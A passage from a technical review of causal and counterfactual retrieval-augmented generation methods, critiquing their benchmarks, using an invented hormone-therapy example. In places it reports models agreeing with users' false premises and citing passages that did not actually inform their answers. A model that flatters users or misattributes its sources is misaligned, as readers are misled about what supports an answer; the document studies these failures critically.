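5. The model answers the question from the summary.

Step 2 is still a similarity search, though it compares the question with nodes instead of passages. The links from step 1 can express any kind of relationship, because Wang and colleagues used a general-purpose extraction method. Causation plays no role until step 4, when a language model decides which links form a path from cause to effect.

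Their main example is much better than diapers and beer. A user uploads a marketing paper and asks how different combinations of influence tactics affect the chance of winning a sales contract. Ordinary RAG returned passages that mentioned influence tactics but didn't explain how they led to contracts. GraphRAG, a Microsoft system that summarizes clusters of related entities, brought in side topics and gave an answer that was too general. CausalRAG found this path:

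influence tactics → buyer attention → contract award

It could then answer that the tactics work through the buyer's attention, and name the most effective pairs. The question already contained both ends of the path, so the graph supplied the step between them, attention. A passage about attention might have shared few words with the question.

If the marketing paper's authors had mistaken an association for an effect, the path would repeat their mistake.

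### A graph of the hormone passages

The five hormone passages show what else can go wrong. A language model might extract these links:

| Passage | Possible link |
|---|---|
| General explainer | Hormone therapy → relief from hot flashes |
| Cohort study | Hormone therapy → lower cardiovascular risk |
| Cholesterol mechanism | Hormone therapy → lower LDL cholesterol |
| Randomized trial | None between hormone therapy and fewer heart attacks |
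| Analysis by age | Hormone therapy → higher cardiovascular risk, for women in their seventies |

The trial's main finding on heart attacks is that the therapy did not prevent them, and the absence of an effect is hard to represent as an arrow in a causal graph. The cohort study supplies an arrow directly to a benefit, and the cholesterol passage supplies half of a second path, which a model could complete from memory. A search for causal paths could therefore find two that lead to the wrong answer and miss the best evidence against it.

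A careful extractor could avoid this by storing "did not prevent" as a labeled link, which CausalRAG's format allows. It could also record that the trial was randomized. In step 4, CausalRAG prompts the model to assess how credible each causal claim is, using the graph data. If the extractor left out the study design, the model would have to guess.

A graph could also help with confounding if it included the arrows from wealth to both hormone use and heart disease.

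Pearl's causal graphs are also used for calculation. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to add context to language models, describes causal graphs as supporting reasoning about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. For an intervention, this requires data as well as arrows. If wealth, w, is the only confounder, then

P(disease | do(hormones)) = Σw P(disease | hormones, w) P(w)

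With the invented risks for well-off and poorer women, this gives a risk of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 6% = 4%, whether or not the women take hormones. The graph shows that we need to adjust for wealth, and the rates come from the data.

CausalRAG uses the links to find and select text, and makes no such calculation. In Pearl's graphs, a missing arrow is an assumption that one thing has no direct effect on another, whereas in a graph extracted from documents, it may only mean that nobody mentioned an effect.

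### What the CausalRAG scores measure

Wang and colleagues compared CausalRAG with ordinary RAG, two versions of GraphRAG and HippoRAG2. GraphRAG's local search uses the detailed graph, while its global search uses summaries of clusters. The table gives the scores, out of 100, that appear in the paper's text. The others, including all those for ordinary RAG, appear only in a chart.

| System | Context precision | Answer faithfulness | Context recall |
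|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRAG | 92.86 | 78.00 | 49.46 |
| GraphRAG, local search | 89.18 | – | 41.54 |
| GraphRAG, global search | 66.67 | below 55.3 | – |
| HippoRAG2 | 73.72 | 67.36 | – |

CausalRAG's precision is very high, but GraphRAG's local search scores within four points of it without a causal step. CausalRAG's recall of 49.46 suggests that it missed about half of the needed information.

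The test used only 21,285 tokens of academic text, about a third more than the single marketing paper in the example. Wang and colleagues' percentages for each subject are consistent with 98 texts, which would average about 217 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract. A language model could read the whole collection in one prompt, but Wang and colleagues did not include this as a comparison.

A language model also wrote the questions, five for each text. The paper prints one set, about a 1989 article on calculating the properties of molecules. One question is about why a certain step is important, and another is about the accuracy the method achieved for boron. None is about what would happen if someone intervened. High scores on such questions would show that CausalRAG is good at finding explanations and details in academic texts, but not that it can distinguish causation from association.

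Wang and colleagues define the precision score by whether retrieved text is causally related to the question, but they calculated it with Ragas, a general-purpose toolkit in which a language model grades RAG systems. According to *ragR* (2026), which describes a version of the toolkit for the programming language R, the grader decides whether each retrieved item was useful in arriving at the answer, so it doesn't check whether the item is causally related to the question.

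The toolkit then combines these decisions into a score that is higher when useful items rank near the top. If a system retrieves three items and the grader marks the first and third as useful, the precision is 1/1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third. The average is 0.83, although only two of the three items were useful. A system that supplied a single useful summary would score 1.

This could favor CausalRAG, because a language model has already summarized its retrieved material. If the grader judged that summary, the high precision may partly reflect how well the model wrote it.

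Faithfulness has the same weakness. In *Ragas* (2023), the original description of the toolkit, the score is

F = |V| / |S|

where S is the set of statements in the answer and V is the set of those that the given context supports. An answer with eight supported statements out of ten scores 0.8. If the context is a summary with a false causal path, an answer that repeats the path gets full marks.

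### Better context or more of it?

Wang and colleagues set k to 3 for every system, which they considered a fair comparison. But with this setting, ordinary RAG retrieves three passages, while CausalRAG starts from three nodes and expands each by three steps. If every node had three links and no two paths met, CausalRAG would reach 66 nodes.

In the paper's own tests, this extra material improved CausalRAG's average score, which rose from 0.534 with k and s both at 1 to 0.824 with both at 5. The average score also rose when CausalRAG was given more of the marketing paper, from 72.43 with the abstract to 74.86 with the introduction and 91.69 with the full text. GraphRAG's scores rose with longer text too.

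The CausalRAG paper doesn't report a test that isolates the effect of causation, such as keeping the expansion but replacing step 4 with an ordinary instruction to summarize whatever helps answer the question. CausalRAG's advantage could therefore come from the causal paths, the extra text or the additional call to a language model.

In *CausalRAG2*, a later paper from the same university, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran the original CausalRAG and found that it used an average of 5,468 tokens per question, compared with 1,017 for ordinary RAG. It still retrieved less of the needed evidence than ordinary RAG on five of their ten question sets, but its answers matched the reference answers better on nine, so the extra processing seems to have helped in some way.

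### Checking the graph and the answer with CDF-RAG

Khatibi and colleagues' CDF-RAG adds causal steps before and after the search. To build its graph, a small language model extracts pairs of causes and effects, and GPT-4 then accepts, corrects or rejects each one. Another model, trained through reinforcement learning (which rewards good results), can expand, simplify or split the user's question. The system then searches both the graph and ordinary passages.

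After the model writes an answer, CDF-RAG checks what share of the retrieved causal links the answer preserves:

S = (number of retrieved links that the answer supports) / (number of retrieved links)

If S is too low, the model has to answer again under stricter instructions. But if the search returns ten links and the question concerns only two, a short, correct answer could score 0.2. And if the graph contained the cohort study's arrow from hormones to a healthier heart, an answer that correctly denied this effect would score lower than one that repeated it.

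GPT-4's check of the graph doesn't solve this problem, because GPT-4 is instructed to judge each pair "based on your internal knowledge and reasoning" and doesn't examine the study behind the claim. A model trained only on text from before 2002 would probably have accepted an arrow from hormones to a lower risk of heart disease.

Khatibi and colleagues tested CDF-RAG on everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and medical exam questions. The table shows the share of correct answers with GPT-4.

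| System | Causal graph? | AdversarialQA | CosmosQA | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDF-RAG | Yes | 89% | 89% | 92% | 94% |
| Gym-RAG | No | 78% | 82% | 83% | 78% |
| RQ-RAG | No | 76% | 80% | 82% | 76% |
| Smart-RAG | No | 74% | 78% | 81% | 74% |
| CausalRAG | Yes | 71% | 76% | 79% | 72% |
| Causal-First Graph RAG | Yes | 68% | 73% | 76% | 68% |

CDF-RAG leads by a wide margin, but the other two causal systems come last on every dataset. Using a causal graph is therefore not enough to beat Gym-RAG, RQ-RAG and Smart-RAG, which mostly improve how the system writes queries or coordinates its searches.

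Khatibi and colleagues also added CDF-RAG's parts one at a time. F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the reference answer, rose from 0.68 for ordinary RAG to 0.74 with the trained query rewriting, and to 0.78 when they added the causal graph. Rewriting the retrieved knowledge and correcting unsupported claims then raised it to 0.86. The graph accounts for 0.04 of the total gain of 0.18, less than the 0.06 from query rewriting. Even that 0.04 may not depend on the graph being causal, because they did not try a non-causal graph in its place.

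Khatibi and colleagues extracted the causal pairs in CDF-RAG's graph from the same four datasets they used for testing. If the extraction included the test questions and their answers, the system could have looked some answers up. On MedMCQA, CDF-RAG scored a perfect 1.00 for retrieving links on verified causal paths, but GPT-4 had also verified the reference graph used for that score.

### Forward and backward chains in CC-RAG

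*CC-RAG* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025) is closer to what people usually mean by causal search. It extracts triples of a cause, a relation and an effect, and joins them into chains. Forward chaining goes from a cause to its effects, and backward chaining goes from an outcome to its causes. A question about why the pound fell would need backward chaining.

Parekh and colleagues tested CC-RAG on Bitcoin price changes and the inherited disorder Gaucher disease. It did better than ordinary RAG and a model without retrieval on "chain similarity", information density and lexical diversity. Human judges and a language model also preferred its answers.

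Information density and lexical diversity describe how an answer is written, so a false explanation of a price crash could score well on both. The judges' preference is more meaningful, but a clear chain of causes can be persuasive even when one of its links is wrong.

Bitcoin also poses a difficulty for CC-RAG's graphs, which cannot contain loops. A rising price can attract buyers, who push the price up further, so the graph needs separate nodes for the price at different times. Gaucher disease fits more easily, because a faulty gene leads to an enzyme shortage and then to damage in the body.

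### Causal gates in CausalRAG2

In larger graphs, a search can get stuck in one cluster and never reach evidence in another. CausalRAG2 addresses this by using an algorithm to divide the graph into modules of closely linked nodes, then giving a language model summaries of pairs of modules. If the model rates a causal connection as plausible, the system adds a "causal gate" that lets searches cross between them. Before the system writes an answer, a language model separates the retrieved items into causal evidence and spurious associations.

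The gates have no direction, so a gate between modules on hormone therapy and heart disease would help a search move between them but wouldn't record which affects which. Wang and colleagues also say they use "causal" to mean logical dependencies and sequences of events described in the text. Under that definition, a gate can be valid even if the text's causal claim is false.

They do compare causal gates with other kinds, which is the most direct test of causation in any of these papers. Using 500 questions about computer science papers, they compared three ways of building gates, with the same number of gates in each. The table shows F1, context recall and a grader's rating of how relevant the answers were.

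| Gates between modules | F1 | Context recall | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.86 | 59.26 | 46.65 |
| Most similar in meaning | 24.87 | 59.37 | 47.14 |
| Causal, chosen by a language model | 31.62 | 60.98 | 58.31 |

Causal gates produced clearly better answers, so the improvement doesn't come simply from adding more links. Adding 25% more gates at random, without removing any good ones, lowered F1 to 27.87. Two experts checked 200 of the causal gates and accepted 191.

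But the causal gates had another advantage, because a language model had read both summaries before approving each one, while the other gates came from chance or a similarity score. The same model might have done just as well by choosing modules that were useful to read together, without any mention of causes. Context recall was nearly the same for all three kinds, so the causal gates retrieved little more of the needed evidence. They may instead have brought in less irrelevant material.

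The main tests used ten general question sets. Five were existing collections, including questions from Google and Bing users. Wang and colleagues created the other five from recent academic papers, and those questions require information from at least three sentences. CausalRAG2 had the highest F1 on nine of the ten. On computer science papers, its lead over ordinary RAG was small, 31.60 to 28.87.

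Some of the larger leads are hard to interpret. On HotpotQA, CausalRAG2 had an F1 of 64.83 and ordinary RAG had 6.68, even though ordinary RAG retrieved slightly more of the needed evidence. A model without retrieval scored 14.38. Since F1 counts matching words, differences in answer length or format may explain much of this gap.

One example shows how relying on a plausible mechanism instead of a study's result can give the wrong answer. The question was how a phosphorus shortage affects the enzyme acid phosphatase in oil palms. Plants often make more of this enzyme when phosphorus is scarce, and the filtering model's draft answer predicted an increase. But the study found higher activity when phosphorus was plentiful. CausalRAG2's final answer followed the study, so retrieval corrected the draft.

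### Causal graphs against other graphs

*Structure Over Scale* (Saouda, Bale and colleagues, 2026) describes HCG-RAG, a system that uses a causal graph only to choose passages. The system first defines a limited set of variables, such as how well a treatment works for a certain disease. It then uses a language model to infer which variables affect which others, draws an arrow for each effect and attaches supporting passages to it. To answer a question, the system finds the variables closest to it, follows the arrows for up to four steps and gives the attached passages, but not the graph, to the answering model.

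The researchers, at Boston Consulting Group, used the same language model and embedding model for every system. The table shows correctness scores from 0 to 1 on 2,062 medical questions and 375 questions about epilepsy. The HCG-RAG scores are for the second smallest of its several sizes.

| System | Type of graph | Medical | Epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | None | 0.608 | 0.397 |
| LightRAG | Entities and relationships | 0.673 | 0.334 |
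| Fast-GraphRAG | Entities and relationships | 0.690 | 0.569 |
| GraphRAG, local search | Entities with cluster summaries | 0.654 | 0.606 |
| HCG-RAG | Causal | 0.668 | 0.604 |

The causal graph improved on ordinary RAG by 6 points on the medical questions and 21 on the epilepsy questions. Most of the epilepsy questions require several steps of reasoning, and some are about mechanisms or counterfactuals, so this is good evidence that a causal graph can help with such questions. But GraphRAG did equally well on the epilepsy questions without a causal graph, and Fast-GraphRAG did better on the medical questions.

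On questions about novels, HCG-RAG scored 0.524, below ordinary RAG's 0.544. Saouda and colleagues think this is because novels lack the kind of causal structure their graph is designed to capture.

When the model was given the names and arrows from the graph instead of the passages, its score on the medical questions fell from 0.668 to 0.480. The arrows helped find evidence but were a poor substitute for it, probably because an arrow leaves out most of what a passage contains, such as who took part in a study.

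HCG-RAG's clearest advantage is that its graphs are small. Its medical graphs had between 333 and 1,583 nodes, while the other systems' had about 5,000 or more. An expert could realistically read a graph that small and correct a wrong arrow, and the correction would affect every later search. Two neurologists checked the epilepsy questions, but nobody systematically checked the arrows, so the study doesn't show how many were right.

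Ngo and Rahgozar (2026) report an even closer result in *Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening*. They tested three systems on 234 abstracts about exercise for people with dementia. Human assessors scored each answer out of ten.

| System | Score out of 100 | Typical answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Causal agent | 95 | 1,600–1,800 words |
| LightRAG | 94 | 600–900 words |
| Language model without retrieval | 34 | 250–400 words |

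The test had only ten questions, and each system answered each question once, so the one-point difference could come from a single mark on a single answer. LightRAG uses a graph of entities and relationships in addition to similarity search. The causal agent uses LightRAG for its searches, so both systems had access to the same evidence. The comparison therefore tests whether adding causal analysis and diagrams improves the answers, and there was almost no difference in accuracy.

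Most of the questions required little causal analysis. One asked how many weeks an exercise program lasted, and another a study's sample size. A model without the abstracts had little chance of answering some of these correctly, which explains much of its low score. Only a few questions were causal, such as which duration of exercise is best for improving cognition.

Ngo and Rahgozar emphasize that the causal agent produced no hallucinations, but neither did LightRAG. Ten answers without a hallucination is also weak evidence of reliability. A system that hallucinates in 10% of its answers would match that result about a third of the time.

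The diagrams may still be useful to readers. One shows that exercise increases BDNF, a protein that supports nerve cells, and that this increase leads to a larger hippocampus and better memory. A doctor could check each arrow separately. Ngo and Rahgozar set out to study whether clinicians trust such diagrams more than text, but they report no ratings from clinicians.

### A causal graph of the search itself

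Liu and colleagues instead use a causal graph to represent the search itself. They divide a retrieved document's keywords into those it shares with the question (group A) and the rest (group B).

The graph has arrows from A to the question and the document, from B (the leftover keywords) to the document and an ideal answer, and from the question to the ideal answer. The document is a collider because two arrows point into it. In this graph, the question and the leftover keywords are unrelated before the search, but selecting a document can make them related, because the document may have been selected for either group of keywords.

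A simpler example is a college that admits students for good grades or athletic talent. Even if grades and talent are unrelated among all applicants, they may be related among those admitted, because an admitted student with poor grades is probably a good athlete.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the leftover keywords should contain information about whether a retrieved document answers the question. They score a document by

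score = cos(E(q), v)

where E(q) is the question's embedding and v is the weighted average of the leftover keywords' embeddings. Suppose the question is at (3, 4), as in the toy example, and a document has two leftover keywords. One is at (0, 1) with a weight of 2, and the other is at (3, 1) with a weight of 1. Their weighted average is (1, 1), so the score is 7 / (5 × √2), or about 0.99.

The college example shows a gap in the argument, because selection there made grades and athletic talent negatively related. Liu and colleagues' graph likewise implies only that the question and the leftover keywords may be related. Whether a higher similarity means a better document has to be tested.

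The test used eight small sets of documents, each with one correct document and two distractors filled with words from the question. Plain similarity gave the correct document an average rank of 2.88. A reranker improved this only to 2.63, while the leftover-keyword score improved it to 1.25.

An earlier version of the score, which removed only exact matches, did no better than the reranker. Liu and colleagues then also removed words similar in meaning to those in the question. Because they made this change after studying failures on the same eight sets, the 1.25 is probably too optimistic.

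The findings were very different on public benchmarks, where each method reordered the top 20 results. The table shows nDCG@10, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | SciFact | NFCorpus | ArguAna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity | 0.642 | 0.317 | 0.398 |
| Reranker | 0.716 | 0.337 | 0.470 |
| Leftover keywords | 0.157 | 0.136 | 0.213 |
| Similarity and leftover keywords combined | 0.550 | 0.266 | 0.316 |

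In SciFact, each query is a scientific claim, and the system has to find abstracts with evidence about it. The claims often restate the abstracts' findings, so shared words are the best clue to which abstracts are relevant. The new method removes those words. What remains is designed to differ from the query, so ranking documents by it favors the wrong ones.

The hormone question looks more like SciFact than like the eight test sets. A good trial abstract would probably mention hormone therapy, risk and heart disease. The method would discard those terms and rank the abstract by words such as "placebo" and "randomized", which aren't especially close in meaning to the question.

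Liu and colleagues recommend the method only for collections with many keyword-heavy distractors. They couldn't identify such collections from the search results alone, so they suggest labeling about 30 sample questions and using the method only if it improves the ranking.

Even where the method works, the arrows in its graph link texts and keywords. They don't represent the effects of hormones, wealth or anything else the documents describe.

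In *CARA*, a separate group (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly draws a similar distinction. They call evidence causally relevant if it contributes to the answer, whether or not it describes a cause. Suppose someone asks which medicine a patient should avoid. A note listing the patient's current medicines has more words in common with the question, but a record reading "Allergy: amoxicillin" answers it.

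CARA has a language model give each piece of evidence two scores, one for how much adding it would help answer the question and one for how much removing it would hurt. The model predicts these scores, and CARA doesn't check them by generating the answer again without the evidence.

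## Counterfactual checks on the question, the evidence and the answer

A counterfactual check involves making a change and observing the result, whereas CARA only predicts the effect of a change. Researchers have built checks that change the question, the retrieved passages, the supposed cause or the answer itself, and each kind tests something different.

| What changes | What the check compares | What it mainly tests |
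|---|---|---|
| The question, to a similar one with a different answer | How well a passage fits each question | Support |
| The question, to a misleading wording of the same one | The answers to both wordings | Stability of the answer |
| A passage | The answers before and after | Reliance |
| The supposed cause | What a graph implies with and without the cause | Support from the graph's sources |
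| The answer, which the model has to assume is wrong | The old and new answers | Stability of the answer |

None of these checks adds a new observation of the world, so passing one can't show that an answer is true.

### Similar questions with different answers

A search for who played the lead in *The Dark Knight* returns many reviews praising Heath Ledger, who played the Joker. A model may then name Ledger instead of Christian Bale. CF-RAG, the system in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compares the passages with similar questions, such as who played the main villain. A review of Ledger's performance fits the villain question at least as well as the original, so it is weak evidence about the lead.

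CF-RAG works in four steps:

1. It writes three questions on the same topic that should have different answers, by changing a role, date, name or category.
2. It searches for all four questions and removes duplicates and poor passages.
3. It sorts the rest into four clusters by topic and samples three sets of passages from them. The model drafts an answer from each set.
4. It scores the drafts and returns the best one, or combines them if they conflict strongly.

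A draft's score is

score = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × D

where C measures how well the draft agrees with its passages. D is the average, over those passages, of

s(q, e) − max s(q′, e)

Here, s is a reranker's rating of how well passage e fits a question, q is the original question, and the maximum is over the three variants q′. A passage gets a high value only if it fits the original question much better than it fits any variant.

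Suppose one variant of the hormone question is whether hormones lower LDL cholesterol and another is whether they raise the risk of stroke. The ratings below are invented.

| Passage | Fit to the original | Best fit to a variant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol mechanism | 0.7 | 0.9 (cholesterol) | −0.2 |
| Randomized trial | 0.9 | 0.8 (stroke) | +0.1 |
| Cohort study | 0.9 | 0.5 (stroke) | +0.4 |

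The check catches the misleading cholesterol passage, but it also penalizes the trial for reporting strokes as well as heart attacks, and it favors the cohort study. A variant about association, such as whether women who take hormones get less heart disease, could lower the cohort study's score. But CF-RAG keeps a variant only if its answer differs from the answer to the original question, and the system could detect that difference only if it had already identified the association as misleading.

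The table shows how often CF-RAG and other systems gave exactly the expected answer. Self-RAG uses a model trained to critique what it retrieves, and Speculative RAG drafts several answers from different sets of passages.

| System | Language model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | PopQA | MuSiQue | PubHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Llama-3-8B | 36.0% | 31.1% | 42.5% | 21.4% | 48.6% |
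| Self-RAG | Llama-2-7B | 28.5% | 64.4% | 54.0% | 20.6% | 73.2% |
| Speculative RAG | Mistral-7B | 49.0% | 74.2% | 57.5% | 31.6% | 76.6% |
| CF-RAG | Llama-2-7B | 79.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% | 48.8% | 78.2% |
| CF-RAG | Llama-3-8B | 88.6% | 81.0% | 73.6% | 54.6% | 83.4% |

The HotpotQA score is surprisingly high for such a small model. LogicRAG and HippoRAG2 scored about 55% and 57% on that dataset with GPT-4o-mini, even though an answer only had to contain the expected words to count as correct.

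The counterfactual parts also account for only some of the gain. Without the similar questions, CF-RAG's HotpotQA score fell from 88.6% to 78.5%, and without the score D it fell to 73.2%. Even 73.2% is twice ordinary RAG's score, so about 37 of the 53 points gained must come from something else, such as drafting several answers. A test with 16 added distracting passages is more encouraging for the method as a whole, because CF-RAG still scored 60.6% while ordinary RAG fell to 8.6%.

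### Questions that assume part of the answer

*Beyond Semantic Relevance* gives the example of someone who believes that shark cartilage cures cancer and asks, "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" The passages most similar to this question are likely to share its premise, including pseudoscience and personal stories. A model that already tends to agree with users may read them and confirm that the cure works. A page explaining that the treatment doesn't work may use different words and rank too low to reach the model.

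The paper's system, CoRM-RAG, looks for passages that lead a model to the right answer even when the question is misleading. To train it, the researchers had a language model rewrite Google users' questions in three ways:

- **False premise.** The question of who painted the Mona Lisa refers to it as Michelangelo's portrait.
- **Confirmation bias.** The question of who runs Apple begins by stating that Steve Jobs still does.
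- **Distraction.** An unrelated sentence follows the question, such as one about the eyes of the mantis shrimp.

Another model then answered the rewritten questions with one document at a time in its prompt. The document's robustness score is

s(d) = (rewritten questions answered correctly) / (rewritten questions)

With five rewritten questions, a document that led to four correct answers would score 0.8. Running this test on every search result would be too slow, so the researchers trained a reranker to predict the score. The reranker reorders the top 100 results, and the system can abstain if no passage scores above a chosen threshold.

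The table shows the share of correct answers from Qwen-3-8B with different ways of ranking passages. The misleading questions are rewritten versions of the ordinary ones, and the questions in the last set invite common misconceptions.

| Ranking method | Ordinary questions | Misleading questions | Common misconceptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 45.8% | 39.5% | 34.9% | 25 ms |
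| Ordinary reranker | 46.1% | 40.9% | 35.5% | 210 ms |
| Reranker trained on misleading questions | 54.3% | 48.0% | 45.8% | 210 ms |
| GPT-4o as reranker | 54.5% | 51.0% | 46.5% | about 20 s |
| CoRM-RAG | 53.9% | 52.6% | 47.0% | 215 ms |

Misleading wording lowered embedding search's score by 6.3 points and CoRM-RAG's by only 1.3. It also affected the ranking of passages. When the top 100 results for a misleading question contained the answer, the ordinary reranker put a passage containing it first 36.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for CoRM-RAG.

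However, a simpler reranker trained on the same misleading questions achieved 7.1 of the 11.7 points that CoRM-RAG gained over the ordinary reranker. On common misconceptions, CoRM-RAG beat the simpler reranker by only 1.2 points. The training may also not carry over to other kinds of bias. When the researchers left confirmation bias out of the training, accuracy on confirmation-bias questions fell from 53.5% to 45.2%.

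*Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) had three models write news headlines about correlations and found that they were more likely to imply causation when the prompt misleadingly did so.

A misleading version of the hormone question would be, "Since hormones protect women's arteries, how much does hormone therapy lower the risk of heart disease?" The search would probably favor the cohort study, which reports a lower risk. The trial passage should have a high robustness score, because it directly contradicts the premise.

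But CoRM-RAG credits a document only when the model's answer matches the answer key. If researchers had built the training set in 2001, the key might have said that hormones lower the risk, and passages from cohort studies would have scored high. CoRM-RAG can make answers more stable, but it relies on the answer key being correct.

### Removing, replacing and duplicating passages

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) measure what a passage contributes by changing it and asking the question again. They remove it, replace it with a related passage that doesn't support the answer, or add a second copy. In their tests, a keyword search supplied five passages per question, and they usually changed one that the model had reported using. The table shows the share of correct answers.

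| Change | Qwen-3 8B, HotpotQA | Qwen-3 8B, 2WikiMultihopQA | GPT-5.2, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| Passage removed | 28.5% | 39.0% | 48.0% |
| Passage replaced | 27.0% | 37.0% | 49.0% |
| Passage duplicated | 58.5% | 51.0% | 67.0% |

Qwen answered 22.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any passages, so losing one important passage removed most of the benefit of retrieval. In a separate test, Qwen's accuracy was 35.4% whether the replacement passage was random, similar to the question or similar to the original passage. Losing the needed evidence seems to have mattered more than what replaced it.

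Duplicating a passage rarely changed whether the answer was correct, but it could change the model's stated confidence. For one question about two musical acts, duplicating a passage lowered Qwen's confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing its correct answer.

Tests that remove one passage at a time can miss evidence that the model uses. Jain and Vedam examined 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. Removing one lowered the average F1 score by about 0.2, while removing both lowered it by 0.49. For 13.7% of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both made the answer fail.

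The same thing could happen with the hormone passages. Suppose a system answers that hormones lower the risk of heart disease and cites the cohort study. A developer removes the study, but the answer stays the same because the cholesterol passage also suggests a benefit. Removing only the cholesterol passage doesn't change the answer either. If removing both passages changes it, the answer depended on having at least one of them, even though removing either one alone made it seem irrelevant.

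Relying on retrieved passages can make a system less accurate. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to use only its passages was about six points less accurate than the same model without passages. The model had learned that the football player Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it answered "Not enough information" when the passages left this out. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison is not exact.

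Some tests reward a model for repeating false information. *Search From the Start* (2026) changes Albert Einstein's birth year from 1879 to 1889 in the evidence and measures whether the model comes to prefer 1889. *FIDES* (2026) replaces names with plausible wrong ones and counts answers from memory as errors. This is a sensible way to isolate a model's reliance on the supplied evidence, but a high score does not show that the model's answers are accurate.

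Jain and Vedam warn that their results show "Interventional sensitivity, not strong causality". Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and changes how the model divides its attention among the rest, so the measured effect may not come entirely from the passage's content.

### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalized citations by editing passages. They took a short phrase a model had cited, added it to another passage and asked the question again. If the model now cited the edited passage for that phrase, they took this as a sign of post-rationalization. This happened 57% of the time when the edited passage was one the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 12% of the time when it was a random passage.

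Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

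For relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. These rates are much lower than 57%, partly because the two studies counted differently. Wallat and colleagues appear to have counted only the cases in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer, about two-thirds of the total. Their model could also cite several passages for one statement, so it could add the edited passage without dropping the original, whereas Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence.

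As a control, Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cites the same passage without the added words. This matters most for passages that the model already cites for a different sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 100% of the time without the edit and 79–90% of the time after it, so the high rate after the edit doesn't show that the added words caused the citations.

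They also tested three search agents trained from the same model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents' citations were about as unreliable as the original model's, and one agent's were slightly worse. The study could only detect changes of about seven points or more, so the training may have had a smaller effect, but it didn't solve the problem.

A citation that changes because of four added words is poor evidence of what the model used. But the change doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model could have learned the answer from the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone are not enough to tell which happened, and looks for the parts of a model's network that influence its citations.

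Asking the model what it relied on doesn't work well either. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B an average of about nine documents on disputed yes-or-no questions and asked which one would change its answer most if removed. Its choice matched the result of removing each document on only 26% of 200 questions, though guessing would have matched on about 11%. The documents had little effect on this model's answers overall, so several may have been nearly tied for the largest effect.

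Naphade's tests also show that relying on whatever the search returns is risky. Paraphrased copies of one opposing document changed Llama's answer in 69.8% of cases, compared with 62.9% for different opposing documents. If five news articles repeat the same cohort study, a model could treat them as stronger evidence than they are.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a similar problem in legal reasoning without retrieval. The models named the correct legal authority in at least two-thirds of cases, but often gave the same verdict when the researchers swapped that authority for an unrelated one. On human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed 30–77% of the time. Some unchanged verdicts could be correct, because two different laws can lead to the same result.

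### Removing the supposed cause

*Causal-Counterfactual RAG* (Khadilkar and Gupta, 2025) describes a system that tries to check whether a cause was necessary for an outcome. It uses a causal graph that a language model has extracted from documents. Given a question, the system finds the outcome in the graph and follows the arrows back to possible causes. For each cause, a language model writes the opposite, such as "the company did not raise its prices". The system then looks for a matching event in the graph and follows the arrows forward from it. If they don't lead to the outcome, the system concludes that the original cause was necessary.

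The researchers compared the system with ordinary RAG on questions that a language model had written about academic papers and other documents.

| Measure | Ordinary RAG | Causal-Counterfactual RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval precision | 60.13 | 80.57 |
| Retrieval recall | 74.58 | 78.18 |
| Causal chain integrity | 53.62 | 75.58 |
| Counterfactual robustness | 49.12 | 69.90 |

The last two scores are weaker tests than their names suggest, because both combine the answer's similarity to a reference answer with a language model's rating of its quality. Khadilkar and Gupta also didn't test the causal graph without the counterfactual step, so that step may have contributed little to the improvement.

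The check could repeat the cohort study's mistake when applied to the hormone passages. Suppose the graph contains an arrow from hormone therapy to lower cardiovascular risk, and another from not taking hormones to higher risk. The system replaces "takes hormones" with "does not take hormones", follows the second arrow and reaches higher risk, so it treats hormones as necessary for the lower risk.

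The invented example about wealth shows why this is wrong. There were 28 cases among 1,000 users and 52 among 1,000 non-users, so the graph suggests that the users would have had the non-users' higher rate without hormones. But the users had fewer cases because more of them were well-off, so the expected number without hormones would still have been 28.

The check has to change only whether each woman takes hormones and keep her wealth the same. Searching a collection of text for "does not take hormones" instead finds statements about a different group of women. The graph may also have no matching event, and a lack of text about what happens without a cause doesn't mean that the outcome would disappear.

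Khadilkar and Gupta acknowledge that the language model can mistake correlation for causation when it builds the graph, which then stores the error as fact. The check therefore tests whether a causal claim fits the graph's sources, not whether it is true.

### Telling the model that its answer is wrong

A developer can also challenge the answer directly. *Controlling Risk of Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2024) does this with two prompts. The first instructs the model to assume that its answer is wrong because the passages it used were poor, and to choose again. The second attributes the error to how the model used the passages.

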